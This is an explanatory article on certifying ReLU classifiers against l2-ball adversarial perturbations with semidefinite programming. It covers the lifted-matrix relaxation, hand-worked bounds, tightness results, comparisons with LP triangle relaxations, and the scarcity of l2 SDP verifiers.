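# Certifying neural networks against l2 perturbations with semidefinite programming, and why few tools do it

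## What does it mean to certify a network against l2 perturbations?

An alteration too small for a person to notice can change how a neural network classifies an image. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples, and defences against them have often failed. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, cite one defence that attackers broke in five days and seven more, all from the same 2018 conference, that a single team broke. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no input within a given distance of an image changes the classifier's answer, so it covers every attack that stays within that distance, including attacks not yet invented.

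The two usual ways to measure distance are the Euclidean distance, written l2, and the largest change to any single pixel, written l-infinity. For l2, *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes semidefinite programming (SDP), a branch of convex optimisation, as the preferred approach, because it captures how a network's neurons depend on one another. Most SDP verifiers are nevertheless designed for l-infinity.

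### The classifier and its robustness margin

A ReLU classifier takes a vector x of n numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. Every layer except the last then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), to each entry. The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

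Take an image x̂ that the network correctly assigns to class i, and let j be a rival class. Certification concerns the smallest lead that class i keeps over class j while x ranges over an allowed set X around x̂:

d_j = minimum over x in X of ( f_i(x) − f_j(x) )

This smallest lead is the robustness margin. If it is positive for every rival, no allowed input changes the answer. An image from a ten-class problem needs nine such minimisations, and *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (Wang, Jha and Dvijotham, 2023) points out that they can run in parallel. Many papers instead maximise the rival's lead, which is the same problem with the sign reversed.

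A proven positive lower bound on d_j for every rival guarantees robustness, so the exact values are not needed. From here on, "certificate" means such a set of bounds. Each certificate covers one image and one radius. For a whole network, researchers report verified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at a stated radius. One can also fix the image and search for the largest radius that the verifier can certify. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) did this in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. The radius they obtained is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

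### The ball and the box

The l2 ball of radius ρ contains every input whose Euclidean distance from x̂ is at most ρ. This is a single constraint on all coordinates together, (x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)² ≤ ρ². The l-infinity box of half-width ε instead constrains each coordinate separately, to within ε of its value in x̂.

For example, images in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits are 28 by 28 pixels, so n = 784. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ρ = 1, the ball contains an image in which one pixel has changed from black to white, and also one in which 100 pixels have changed by 0.1 each. If all 784 pixels change equally, each can change by only about 0.036. The smallest box that contains this ball has ε = ρ, because a perturbation can change a single pixel by ρ. But the corners of the box, where every pixel changes by ρ, are √n·ρ from the centre, which is 28ρ for MNIST. A verifier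 that replaces the ball with the box still produces valid proofs, but it must prove robustness to perturbations up to 28 times too long. This is why bound propagation, the family of fast methods that carry linear bounds through a network layer by layer, loses so much precision on balls.

The box suits errors that change each pixel separately, up to a fixed tolerance. The ball limits the total change, so a large shift in one pixel leaves less room for the others. Neither describes everything that can go wrong with a photograph. Raghunathan and colleagues noted that many successful attacks use clearly visible but inconspicuous changes, which fall outside any small ball or box.

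An l2 ball can also be used in a way that partly meets this objection. Realistic changes, such as weather or graffiti on a traffic sign, can be almost impossible to write down as equations, so Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learned sets of allowed changes from pairs of images, one an altered version of the other. They trained a generator g that takes an original image x and a short latent code z and produces an altered image. The allowed set is every g(z, x) whose code lies in an l2 ball, after a rescaling determined by the generator's training. They built such sets for common image corruptions and for real changes of lighting. Placing the generator in front of the classifier and treating the two as one network turns certification against a change of lighting into certification against an l2 ball of codes, provided the verifier can handle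 the generator's layers. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so Wong and Kolter added a check that an ordinary ball does not need, measuring how closely their sets approximate real altered images.

### Why exact answers are expensive

As long as the input to every ReLU stays on one side of zero, the network computes an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), which is easy to minimise over a ball or a box. The problem is hard because there can be so many on-off patterns to consider. A network with only 64 ReLUs has up to 2⁶⁴ of them, about 18 quintillion, although they may not all occur.

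There is probably no fast general method for exact certification. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most theorists expect that none exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves hardness for networks with a single layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) does so for deep networks only four neurons wide. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. The difficulty does not depend only on precise coincidences among the weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) showed that, under a standard assumption, no exact verifier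 runs in expected polynomial time for every starting network, even after random noise is added to every weight. His theorem concerns the worst starting network, and he does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

Exact verification is also intractable in general on l2 balls. Soltanalian's hardness proof uses a box of inputs, and others use the l1 norm or the whole input space. For l2 balls, Froese and colleagues use a link between networks with one hidden layer and zonotopes, which are sums of line segments. Whether one zonotope lies inside another depends on whether a certain network without constant terms ever gives a positive output. Multiplying such a network's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is positive somewhere inside every ball around the origin, however small. Exact verification on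 an l2 ball would therefore also settle whether one zonotope lies inside another, which is intractable in general.

Verifiers respond to this in one of two ways. A complete verifier, in Soltanalian's definition, must either produce an input that violates the specification or prove that none exists. Early complete verifiers were very slow. Weng and colleagues reported that Reluplex, a 2017 tool, could take a few hours on a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons, and that it was not easy to extend from l-infinity to other norms. Current complete verifiers are far faster but can still run out of time. In the 2025 verification competition, a tool earned ten points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP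 2025)*, 2025).

An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the robustness margin, so it cannot always determine whether a network is robust. The SDP methods are incomplete verifiers. A positive bound for every rival class proves robustness. If a bound is negative, the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, use the term "false negative" for a robust input that the verifier fails to certify.

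### Enclosing the true robustness

Verified accuracy is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper limit. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error. Whenever a step leaves the allowed set, PGD returns to the nearest allowed point, by clipping each pixel if the set is a box or by shortening the perturbation to length ρ if it is a ball. If PGD finds a misclassified input, the image is not robust, but if it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. The share of images for which PGD finds no misclassified input is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

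Wang and colleagues measured both on 200 MNIST images, using l2 balls and a network with 64 hidden ReLUs. They trained one version normally and another on PGD examples of radius 0.5. They computed the certificates with an SDP.

| Training | Radius ρ | Images that survive PGD | Images certified by SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 181 | 126 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 138 | 70 |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 90 | 20 |
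| On PGD examples | 0.3 | 196 | 193 |
| On PGD examples | 0.5 | 191 | 178 |
| On PGD examples | 0.7 | 182 | 161 |

For the network with PGD training, the two limits nearly meet at radius 0.3, with between 193 and 196 of the 200 images truly robust. For the ordinary network at radius 0.7, the number is between 20 and 90. A loose bound, a weak attack or both could cause such a gap, and we can't tell which from the counts alone. Raghunathan and colleagues examined this kind of gap in a 2018 l-infinity experiment, where PGD fooled a four-layer MNIST network on 9% of images and their SDP limited the error to at most 18%. After the attack, the true class led by an average of only 1.2 on the uncertified images, compared with 4.5 on the certified ones. A stronger attack would therefore probably have fooled the network on some of the uncertified images.

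### The triangle around one ReLU

An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound by replacing the network's exact behaviour with a larger, convex set of behaviours over which minimisation is easy. This set includes everything the network can do, so the minimum over it cannot exceed the true minimum.

The simplest such replacement needs pre-activation bounds, which are numbers l and u such that the value y entering a ReLU stays between them for every allowed input. For a first-layer neuron with weight vector w, y can differ from its value at x̂ by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights on a box, and by at most ρ times the Euclidean length of w on a ball. For later layers, a verifier can apply interval arithmetic, which adds up the worst cases of all incoming values as if they could occur together. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes y unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0.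 Only an unstable ReLU, with l below 0 and u above 0, needs approximation.

Picture the graph of an unstable ReLU, with y on the horizontal axis and the output z on the vertical one. It runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs at 45 degrees to (u, u). A straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) closes the bent graph into a triangle, and three inequalities describe it:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

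Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns minimisation over a box into a linear program, called the LP relaxation. The triangle's area is |l|·u/2, so doubling both pre-activation bounds, l and u, quadruples it.

A two-neuron network that Raghunathan and colleagues use as an illustration shows how loose bounds can prevent certification. Its neurons are z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the inputs are centred at zero, and the rival class has the score z₁ + z₂. A constant score of 2.8 for the true class is added here to complete the example. On the box with half-width 1, the rival's score never exceeds 2, so the robustness margin is 0.8 and the network is robust. But each pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2, and at the input (1, 0) both triangles permit an output of 1.5 where the real neurons give 1. The rival's score can then reach 3 in the relaxation, which lowers the bound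 on the margin to −0.2, so the relaxation cannot certify the network. On the l2 ball of radius 1, the true margin is also 0.8, but the pre-activations stay within ±1.41. The triangles are therefore smaller, and the bound rises to about 0.39, which certifies the input. Using the box's pre-activation bounds on the ball would still give a bound of −0.2.

The remaining error comes from treating the ReLUs one at a time. At a given input, a triangle allows z₁ the same range whatever the value of z₂, so both neurons can exceed their real outputs at once. In a large network, thousands of these excesses can add up. On the four-layer network with the 9% attack error, Raghunathan and colleagues' LP relaxation certified none of 1,000 images, partly because its pre-activation bounds came from interval arithmetic.

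### Positive semidefinite matrices and what a solver does with them

A verifier can link neurons by tracking their products, such as z₁z₂, as well as their values. Positive semidefinite matrices make this possible. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Equivalently, M has no negative eigenvalues, or M = LLᵀ for some matrix L.

A two-by-two matrix with diagonal entries a and c and both off-diagonal entries equal to b is positive semidefinite exactly when a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and b² ≤ ac. Suppose that a stands for z₁², c for z₂² and b for z₁z₂. If a = c = 1, then z₁ and z₂ are each 1 or −1, so their product can only be 1 or −1. The condition rules out b = 2 but allows b = 0.5. The SDP is a relaxation because the condition excludes many impossible combinations but not all of them.

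A semidefinite program has a matrix X as its unknown. The user supplies symmetric matrices A₀, A₁, …, Aₘ and limits b₁, …, bₘ. Write ⟨A, X⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries. The program is then:

minimise ⟨A₀, X⟩ subject to ⟨Aₖ, X⟩ ≤ bₖ for k = 1, …, m, with X positive semidefinite

The objective and the listed constraints are linear in the entries of X, as in a linear program. An SDP adds the condition that X be positive semidefinite. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is global. An interior-point solver such as the commercial package MOSEK returns, up to numerical error, an optimal matrix X and the value it attains. It also returns a solution of the dual problem, which consists of one multiplier per constraint. Together, the multipliers yield a lower bound on the minimum. A verifier needs this bound because any lower bound on the relaxation's minimum is also a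 lower bound on the robustness margin. To certify an MNIST image, it needs nine such bounds, one per rival digit, all above zero.

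## How does semidefinite programming certify an l2 ball, and how tight is the bound?

The constraints in a semidefinite program must be linear in the entries of its unknown matrix, but neither a ReLU nor a Euclidean ball is linear. Both can be written as quadratic inequalities, which become linear in the matrix entries when each product of two variables is given its own entry. N. Z. Shor described this technique for general quadratic problems in the 1980s, and it is now called Shor's relaxation. Raghunathan and colleagues applied it in 2018 to ReLU networks of any depth, with a box as the input set. Wang and colleagues later wrote out the program for a ball.

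### The network and the ball as quadratic inequalities

In a network with one hidden layer, hidden neuron i receives yᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is row i of the weight matrix W, and outputs zᵢ = ReLU(yᵢ). A rival class's score minus the true class's score is c·z + c₀, for some fixed vector c and number c₀. The l2 ball is certified if, for every rival class, an upper bound on this difference over the ball is below zero.

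Three inequalities describe a ReLU exactly:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z(z − y) ≤ 0

The first two inequalities make z and z − y non-negative, so their product cannot be negative. The third then forces the product to be zero, so z equals either 0 or y. Since z is at least as large as both, it is the larger of the two.

Wang and colleagues give another exact description of the ReLU, which adds a binary variable s with s(s − 1) = 0, (s − ½)y ≥ 0 and z = sy. Chiu and colleagues give one that splits each pre-activation into a positive part u and a negative part v, with y = u − v and uv = 0. Equivalent descriptions can still give different bounds after relaxation, and Wang and colleagues leave open which one is best. A weaker description, which uses only the fact that the slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1, leads to SDPs for Lipschitz constants.

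The ball is a single quadratic inequality, which expands to

‖x‖² − 2x̂·x + ‖x̂‖² ≤ ρ²

The box needs one inequality for each of the n coordinates:

xⱼ² − 2x̂ⱼxⱼ + x̂ⱼ² ≤ ε² for j = 1, …, n

So far nothing has become easier, because the quadratic program is an exact restatement of the verification problem.

### The lifted matrix

Now stack the number 1, the inputs and the hidden activations into one vector v = (1, x, z), and multiply it by its own transpose. The result is the lifted matrix P = vvᵀ, which has the block form

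```
        | 1   xᵀ   zᵀ |
P   =   | x   X    Y  |
        | z   Yᵀ   Z  |
```

The entry Xⱼₖ stands for the product xⱼxₖ, Yⱼᵢ for xⱼzᵢ, and Zᵢᵢ for zᵢ². Every quadratic inequality above is linear in these entries. For example, zᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ 0 becomes Zᵢᵢ ≤ (WY)ᵢᵢ + bᵢzᵢ.

A matrix of the form vvᵀ is positive semidefinite and has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Conversely, any positive semidefinite matrix of rank one with a 1 in its top left corner has this form. The verification problem is therefore still exact if P must satisfy the linear constraints, be positive semidefinite and have rank one. Of these conditions, only the rank condition is not convex. Shor's relaxation drops it, which leaves:

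maximise c·z + c₀ subject to

- z ≥ 0 and z ≥ Wx + b
- Zᵢᵢ ≤ (WY)ᵢᵢ + bᵢzᵢ for every hidden neuron i
- trace(X) − 2x̂·x + ‖x̂‖² ≤ ρ²
- P positive semidefinite, with top left entry 1

The trace of X is the sum of its diagonal entries X₁₁ + … + Xₙₙ, which represent the squares of the inputs. Every real run of the network still satisfies these constraints, so the bound is valid, but matrices that match no real run can satisfy them too and raise the bound above the true value.

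Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, study relaxations between the exact problem and the convex SDP by limiting the rank of P to at most r. The relaxation is exact at r = 1. Its bound can only weaken as r grows, and it becomes the convex SDP once r reaches the number of rows. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* starts with an exact convex formulation. Its matrices must be completely positive, meaning that they factor as BBᵀ with no negative entry in B. Such programs are intractable in general, and SDP verifiers can be seen as relaxations of them.

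### One trace constraint instead of n separate ones

For the l-infinity box, the third line of the program becomes Xⱼⱼ − 2x̂ⱼxⱼ + x̂ⱼ² ≤ ε² for each j, which gives 784 constraints instead of one for an MNIST image. The ReLU constraints, the objective and the matrix condition stay the same. Raghunathan and colleagues tested only the box. They pointed out that switching to another attack model, such as l2, changes only the input-layer constraints, provided that linear and quadratic inequalities can express the model.

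The two versions do differ in how much room they leave for error. Because P is positive semidefinite, each Xⱼⱼ is at least xⱼ², but it can be larger. The left side of the ball constraint splits into two parts:

‖x − x̂‖² + the sum over j of (Xⱼⱼ − xⱼ²)

The first part is the image's actual movement. The second is how much the "squares" in the matrix exceed the true squares, which is zero when P has rank one. On a ball, the two parts together can total at most ρ² across all pixels, so excess in one pixel leaves less room for movement and for excess in the others. On a box, each pixel has its own limit of ε², so the total excess can reach 784ε² even when the image has not moved.

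### A bound computed by hand

Consider the function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) on the l2 ball of radius 1 around the origin. Its true maximum is √2, at x₁ = x₂ = 1/√2. Here W is the identity and there are no constant terms, so the program reads:

maximise z₁ + z₂ subject to z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, Z₁₁ ≤ Y₁₁, Z₂₂ ≤ Y₂₂, X₁₁ + X₂₂ ≤ 1, and P positive semidefinite

Three steps bound the maximum.

1. Applied to xᵢ and zᵢ, the two-by-two condition for positive semidefinite matrices gives Yᵢᵢ² ≤ XᵢᵢZᵢᵢ. Together with Zᵢᵢ ≤ Yᵢᵢ, this yields Zᵢᵢ² ≤ XᵢᵢZᵢᵢ and hence Zᵢᵢ ≤ Xᵢᵢ.
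2. Applied to 1 and zᵢ, the same condition gives zᵢ² ≤ Zᵢᵢ. Therefore z₁² + z₂² ≤ X₁₁ + X₂₂ ≤ 1.
3. Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 1 have a sum of at most √2.

The SDP value is therefore √2, the network's true maximum on the ball. On the box of half-width 1, the input constraints are X₁₁ ≤ 1 and X₂₂ ≤ 1. The first two steps then give z₁ ≤ 1 and z₂ ≤ 1, so the bound is 2, which the network attains at (1, 1). The triangle relaxation also gives 2 on the box, but on the ball it gives 1 + 1/√2, about 1.71, because its upper bound on each zᵢ is (xᵢ + 1)/2, regardless of the other neuron.

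For the network with z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose triangles were too loose to certify the box, the SDP bound is again exact on the ball but loose on the box. Step 1 now bounds Z₁₁ and Z₂₂ by the matrix's values for (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². These add up to 2(X₁₁ + X₂₂), which is at most 2 on the ball, so z₁² + z₂² ≤ 2 and z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2. On the box, the SDP value is 1 + √2, while the true maximum is 2.

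| Function | Input set | True maximum | Triangles (LP) | SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) | ball, ρ = 1 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) | box, ε = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ball, ρ = 1 | 2 | 2.41 | 2 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | box, ε = 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.41 |

With the true class's score still fixed at 2.8, the SDP certifies the second function on both the ball and the box.

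### Where the excess on the box comes from

Because P factors as LLᵀ, each of its entries is the dot product of two rows of L. These rows give a vector for each variable and a unit vector e for the constant 1. A variable's value is the signed length of its vector's projection onto e, and the matrix entry for the variable's square is the vector's squared length. If P has rank one, all the vectors lie along the line through e, so each variable's value equals its vector's length up to sign. The relaxation lets the vectors tilt away from that line.

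In this picture, the constraint z(z − y) ≤ 0 confines the tip of the vector for z to a solid sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to the tip of the vector for y. The largest value that z can take is

(value of y + length of y) / 2

This bound equals ReLU(y) when the vector lies along e, but exceeds it when the vector is tilted. For example, if y has value 0 but length 1, the relaxed ReLU can output 0.5 instead of 0. Raghunathan and colleagues concluded from this geometry that any constraint that keeps the lengths small makes the relaxation tighter.

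The box limits the length of each input's vector separately, so one vector can tilt away from e without reducing the length allowed for the others. In the last row of the table, the solver assigns x₁ the vector e and x₂ a vector of length 1 perpendicular to e. Then x₂ has the value 0 and the "square" 1, which the box permits. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have the value 1 and the length √2, so each relaxed ReLU can output about 1.21. The ball limits the sum of the squared lengths to 1, so when x₁ = 1, the vector for x₂ must have length zero.

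### Several layers

For a deeper network, v contains the activations of every hidden layer, and the ReLU constraints apply to each pair of consecutive layers. With z⁽ᵏ⁾ as the vector of activations of layer k, these constraints are z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ ≥ 0, z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ ≥ Wₖz⁽ᵏ⁾ + bₖ, and one linear constraint per neuron on the products of activations in neighbouring layers. Chiu and Zhang write this program for an l2 ball of any radius. The ball is represented by the same single trace constraint on the input block, regardless of the number of layers.

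The matrix has one row for the constant, one for each input and one for each hidden neuron. The four-layer MNIST network that Raghunathan and colleagues certified has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, so its matrix has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries.

### When one hidden layer is exact

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) answers the question of how often the bound is exact for a related problem, which is to find the smallest Euclidean distance ‖x − x̂‖ at which the rival wins. The original problem fixes the radius and maximizes the rival's lead. In the related problem, the trace expression from the ball constraint becomes the objective, and a certificate at radius ρ corresponds to a proof that the smallest distance exceeds ρ.

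He found that the SDP for this problem is often loose in practice. To find out why, he studied a restricted version in which the attacker must bring the last layer's activations within distance r of a chosen target ẑ. The activations at which the rival class outscores the correct one form a half-space, and a half-space is the limit of ever larger balls. Misclassification is therefore the limiting case of the restricted problem as r grows without bound and ẑ moves farther away with it.

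He calls the relaxation tight if it has only one optimal solution and that solution has rank one. A rank-one solution does not count if other solutions are also optimal, because an interior-point solver would return one of higher rank.

For a single neuron, the relaxation becomes a problem in plane geometry. Let x be the vector for the neuron's input. The vectors allowed for z form a cap, which is the solid sphere described above with its lower part cut off by a plane. The first step is to find the point of the cap nearest to ẑe. When ẑe lies above the cap, that distance is ‖ẑe − x/2‖ − ‖x/2‖. It must be at most r, and multiplying by two gives

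‖2ẑe − x‖ − ‖x‖ ≤ 2r

The points at which the distances to two fixed points differ by a constant form a hyperbola. The second step finds the point x in the region bounded by this hyperbola that is nearest to x̂e. If the nearest point is the tip of the hyperbola, it lies on the line through e and the relaxation is exact. If x̂e is far away, a point on the curved side can be nearer than the tip, in which case the solution lies off that line and the bound is too low.

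Zhang showed that the relaxation for one neuron is exact if and only if r ≥ |ẑ| or r < ẑ/(1 − min{0, x̂/ẑ}). For the input x̂ = −1 and the target ẑ = 1, it is loose for r from 0.5 up to 1 and exact otherwise. At r = 0.4, the neuron must output at least 0.6, so the input has to move by 1.6, and the SDP bound is also 1.6. At r = 0.8, the true distance is 1.2, but the SDP bound is only 1.04. In that relaxed solution, the neuron's input is −0.28 and its output is 0.24, whereas a real ReLU would output 0.

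His theorem for a whole hidden layer, z = ReLU(Wx), gives two conditions, either of which is enough. One is that the unperturbed image already meets the target, so that the answer is zero. The other consists of two inequalities:

r < ẑ_min / (2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̂ − ẑ‖∞ < ẑ_min² / (2rκ)

Here ẑ_min is the smallest entry of the target, ‖·‖∞ of a vector is its largest absolute entry, and κ = ‖W‖²·‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞ measures how far the rows of W are from being perpendicular and equally long. In words, every neuron must be clearly active at the target, the tolerance r must be small, and the starting image must not be too far away. Since κ is at least 1, r must be less than a quarter of ẑ_min. WWᵀ must also be invertible, which rules out layers with more neurons than inputs.

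Zhang describes these assumptions as mild, and they may be for reaching a given pattern of activations, but they do not make the SDP exact for certification. For any finite r, the restricted problem has a stricter condition than misclassification. Its exact solution is a real adversarial example, so the distance to it is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one, whereas certification requires a lower bound. As r grows and the restricted problem approaches the misclassification problem, the second condition eventually fails.

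### Why a second layer usually breaks exactness

ReLU(ReLU(x)) equals ReLU(x), so Zhang used this two-layer network to isolate the effect of depth. In the one-layer relaxation, the vector for z must lie in a ball around ẑe. In the two-layer relaxation, the vector for the first activation need only lie in the region bounded by a hyperbola, because a second relaxed ReLU separates it from the target.

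If x̂ is negative and the vector z is at an angle θ to e, the shortest distance the input must move is ‖z‖ + |x̂|·cos θ. Tilting z away from e lowers the second term. In the ball, tilting also makes z longer, which can offset this reduction. Along the hyperbola, z lengthens much more slowly, so tilting usually reduces the total distance and the solution leaves the line through e.

With x̂ = −1, ẑ = 1 and r = 0.4, the one-layer relaxation gave the exact distance of 1.6. The same calculation for the two-layer network gives 1.43, although the added ReLU never changes the network's output.

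Zhang's experiments on MNIST agree with the theory. He tested a network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons on images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, and a convolutional network on full-size images. For each setting he solved 1,000 instances, each with one held-out image as the starting point and the activations of another as the target. He counted a solution as rank one if its largest eigenvalue was more than 1,000 times the second largest. On the convolutional network, the success rate was 100% through one layer and 0% through two or more. On the smaller network, the one-layer relaxation failed mostly at intermediate values of r, as the theorem predicts.

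He also increased r on a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, to approach the misclassification problem. The relaxed and actual distances agreed for r between 0.07 and 0.4 and again from 60 upwards, but differed in between. Even where they differed, the image he read off the relaxed solution was a successful attack.

A bound that is loose in Zhang's sense can still certify an image, because certification depends only on the bound's sign. Wang and colleagues certified l2 balls on a network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons, trained on PGD examples of radius 1. Of 200 images, 195 survived PGD at radius 0.7, and the SDP certified 177. At radius 1 the counts were 179 and 142, and at radius 1.3 they were 167 and 90. The SDP therefore certified more than half of the images that survived PGD at each radius, but the gap between the two counts grew from 18 images at radius 0.7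 to 77 at radius 1.3.

### How far the SDP can beat the LP

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the SDP's advantage over the triangle relaxation, which is a linear program (LP), can grow with the size of the network. They considered one hidden layer with d inputs and m neurons, where each weight is +1 or −1 at random and the inputs lie in a box of half-width 1 around the origin. The objective is the sum of the neurons' outputs. The LP bound is at least md/2, while the SDP bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m with probability at least 1 − e^−(d+m). If m = d = n, the LP bound grows like n² and the SDP bound like n^1.5, so their ratio grows like √n.

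The LP half of the proof needs only the point x = 0. Each pre-activation ranges from −d to d over the box, so at x = 0 each triangle permits an output of d/2 where the real neuron gives 0, and all m neurons can do this at once. The SDP half extends the three steps of the hand-worked example. The ReLU constraints limit trace(Z) to at most ‖W‖²·trace(X), where the spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The objective c·z is at most ‖c‖ times the square root of trace(Z). On the box, trace(X) ≤ d, so the bound is √d·‖W‖·‖c‖. For a random sign matrix W, ‖W‖ is only about √m + √d.

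The theorem does not cover l2 balls, but the same argument applies to them. On a ball of radius 1 around the origin, trace(X) ≤ 1, so the SDP bound is at most ‖W‖·‖c‖, which grows like n when m = d = n. Each pre-activation ranges from −√d to √d, so the LP bound from the triangle relaxation is at least m√d/2, which grows like n^1.5. The ratio of the LP bound to the SDP bound is again of order √n. If the LP's pre-activation bounds were computed from the surrounding box instead of the ball, the LP bound would be looser by another factor of √n.

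The SDP benefits from random signs, an objective that sums every neuron and an input at the origin, and trained networks can behave quite differently. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues tested networks on l-infinity boxes with ε = 0.1, including two with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. On the first, trained with a penalty on large gradients, the LP failed to certify 97% of the images and the SDP failed on 20%. On the second, trained to minimise the LP bound itself, the LP failed on 22% and the SDP on 20%. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the difference to how many ReLUs can switch on or off within the box, since the LP's triangle relaxation is exact for a neuron that cannot switch. On a typical image, 75% of the hidden neurons could switch in the first network and 20% in the second.

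### Tightening with pre-activation bounds and cuts

With one hidden layer, the ball constraint directly limits the lengths of the input vectors. Deeper layers have no such constraint of their own, and their vectors can tilt more freely. The remedy is to add bounds on the hidden activations. If the value of an activation z always lies between a and b, then (z − a)(z − b) ≤ 0, and in the lifted matrix this becomes the linear constraint

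Z ≤ (a + b)z − ab

where Z is the diagonal entry for z². The numbers a and b come from the pre-activation bounds, which the verifier computes before it builds the SDP.

For example, in the network ReLU(ReLU(x)) with |x| ≤ 1, the two activations z₁ and z₂ are always equal, so the largest value of z₂ − z₁ should be 0.

- The plain SDP gives 0.5. It assigns z₁ a vector of length 1 at right angles to e, so that z₁ has the value 0 and the "square" 1, and the second relaxed ReLU can then output 0.5.
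- Since z₁ lies between 0 and 1, the solver may also use Z₁₁ ≤ z₁. An activation with the value 0 must now have length 0, and the bound falls to 0.125.
- The second ReLU never receives a negative input, so its triangle shrinks to the line z₂ = z₁. Adding the triangle's upper edge, z₂ ≤ z₁, brings the bound down to 0.

On real networks, the method may not work at all without these constraints. When Raghunathan and colleagues left out the bounds on intermediate activations, their SDP failed on more than 90% of the images. They used simple interval bounds on those activations to get the 18% upper bound on their four-layer network's error.

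The last step in the example adds a linear cut, a linear inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. Triangles make useful cuts because the LP is at least as tight as the SDP for a single ReLU on its own. For example, if a pre-activation is bounded between −1 and 3 and equals 0, the SDP allows an output of up to 0.87, while the triangle allows up to 0.75. Adding the triangle's upper edge to the SDP applies the stricter limit to each neuron and keeps the SDP's links between neurons. Chiu and colleagues credit Batten and colleagues (2021) with tightening the SDP using linear cuts, and Ma and Sojoudi (2020) with using nonconvex cuts.

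Chiu and Zhang measured how tight the bound from such a program can be on l2 balls. PGD attacks on an adversarially trained network showed that its robust accuracy was no more than 77.4%. An LP-based verifier certified 20.9%, and α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2021 and 2022 verification competitions, certified 67.2% before it ran out of time. Chiu and Zhang's relaxation limits the rank of P, which makes it at least as tight as the convex SDP. It certified 76.2% when they added bounds computed by bound propagation.

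## Which tools exist, and why do so few handle l2?

Software that uses SDP to certify networks against l2 perturbations has been scarce, even though an l2 ball needs only one constraint where a box needs hundreds. On small networks, SDP methods can certify almost every image that survives an attack. In March 2023, Wang and colleagues chose to test their SDP framework on l2 balls around given inputs because "there are no tools amenable to our framework" for that task, although other kinds of l2 verifiers existed for comparison. They wrote their own program, ShenBao.

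### What the claim covers

Since the framework produces SDPs, the claim probably means that nobody had released an SDP verifier for l2 balls around a given input. Other software could already certify networks on such balls. Wang and colleagues compared ShenBao with BCP, which combines Lipschitz constants with interval arithmetic and runs on graphics processors (GPUs). Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018, and CROWN, a bound propagation method from the same year, also handle l2. In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko derived l2 guarantees from a network's local gradients, as Raghunathan and colleagues noted.

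The claim also doesn't cover global analysis, which uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much a network's output can change between any two inputs. If the true class leads by more than Lρ at x̂, where L is the Lipschitz constant of this lead, no perturbation of length ρ can eliminate the lead.

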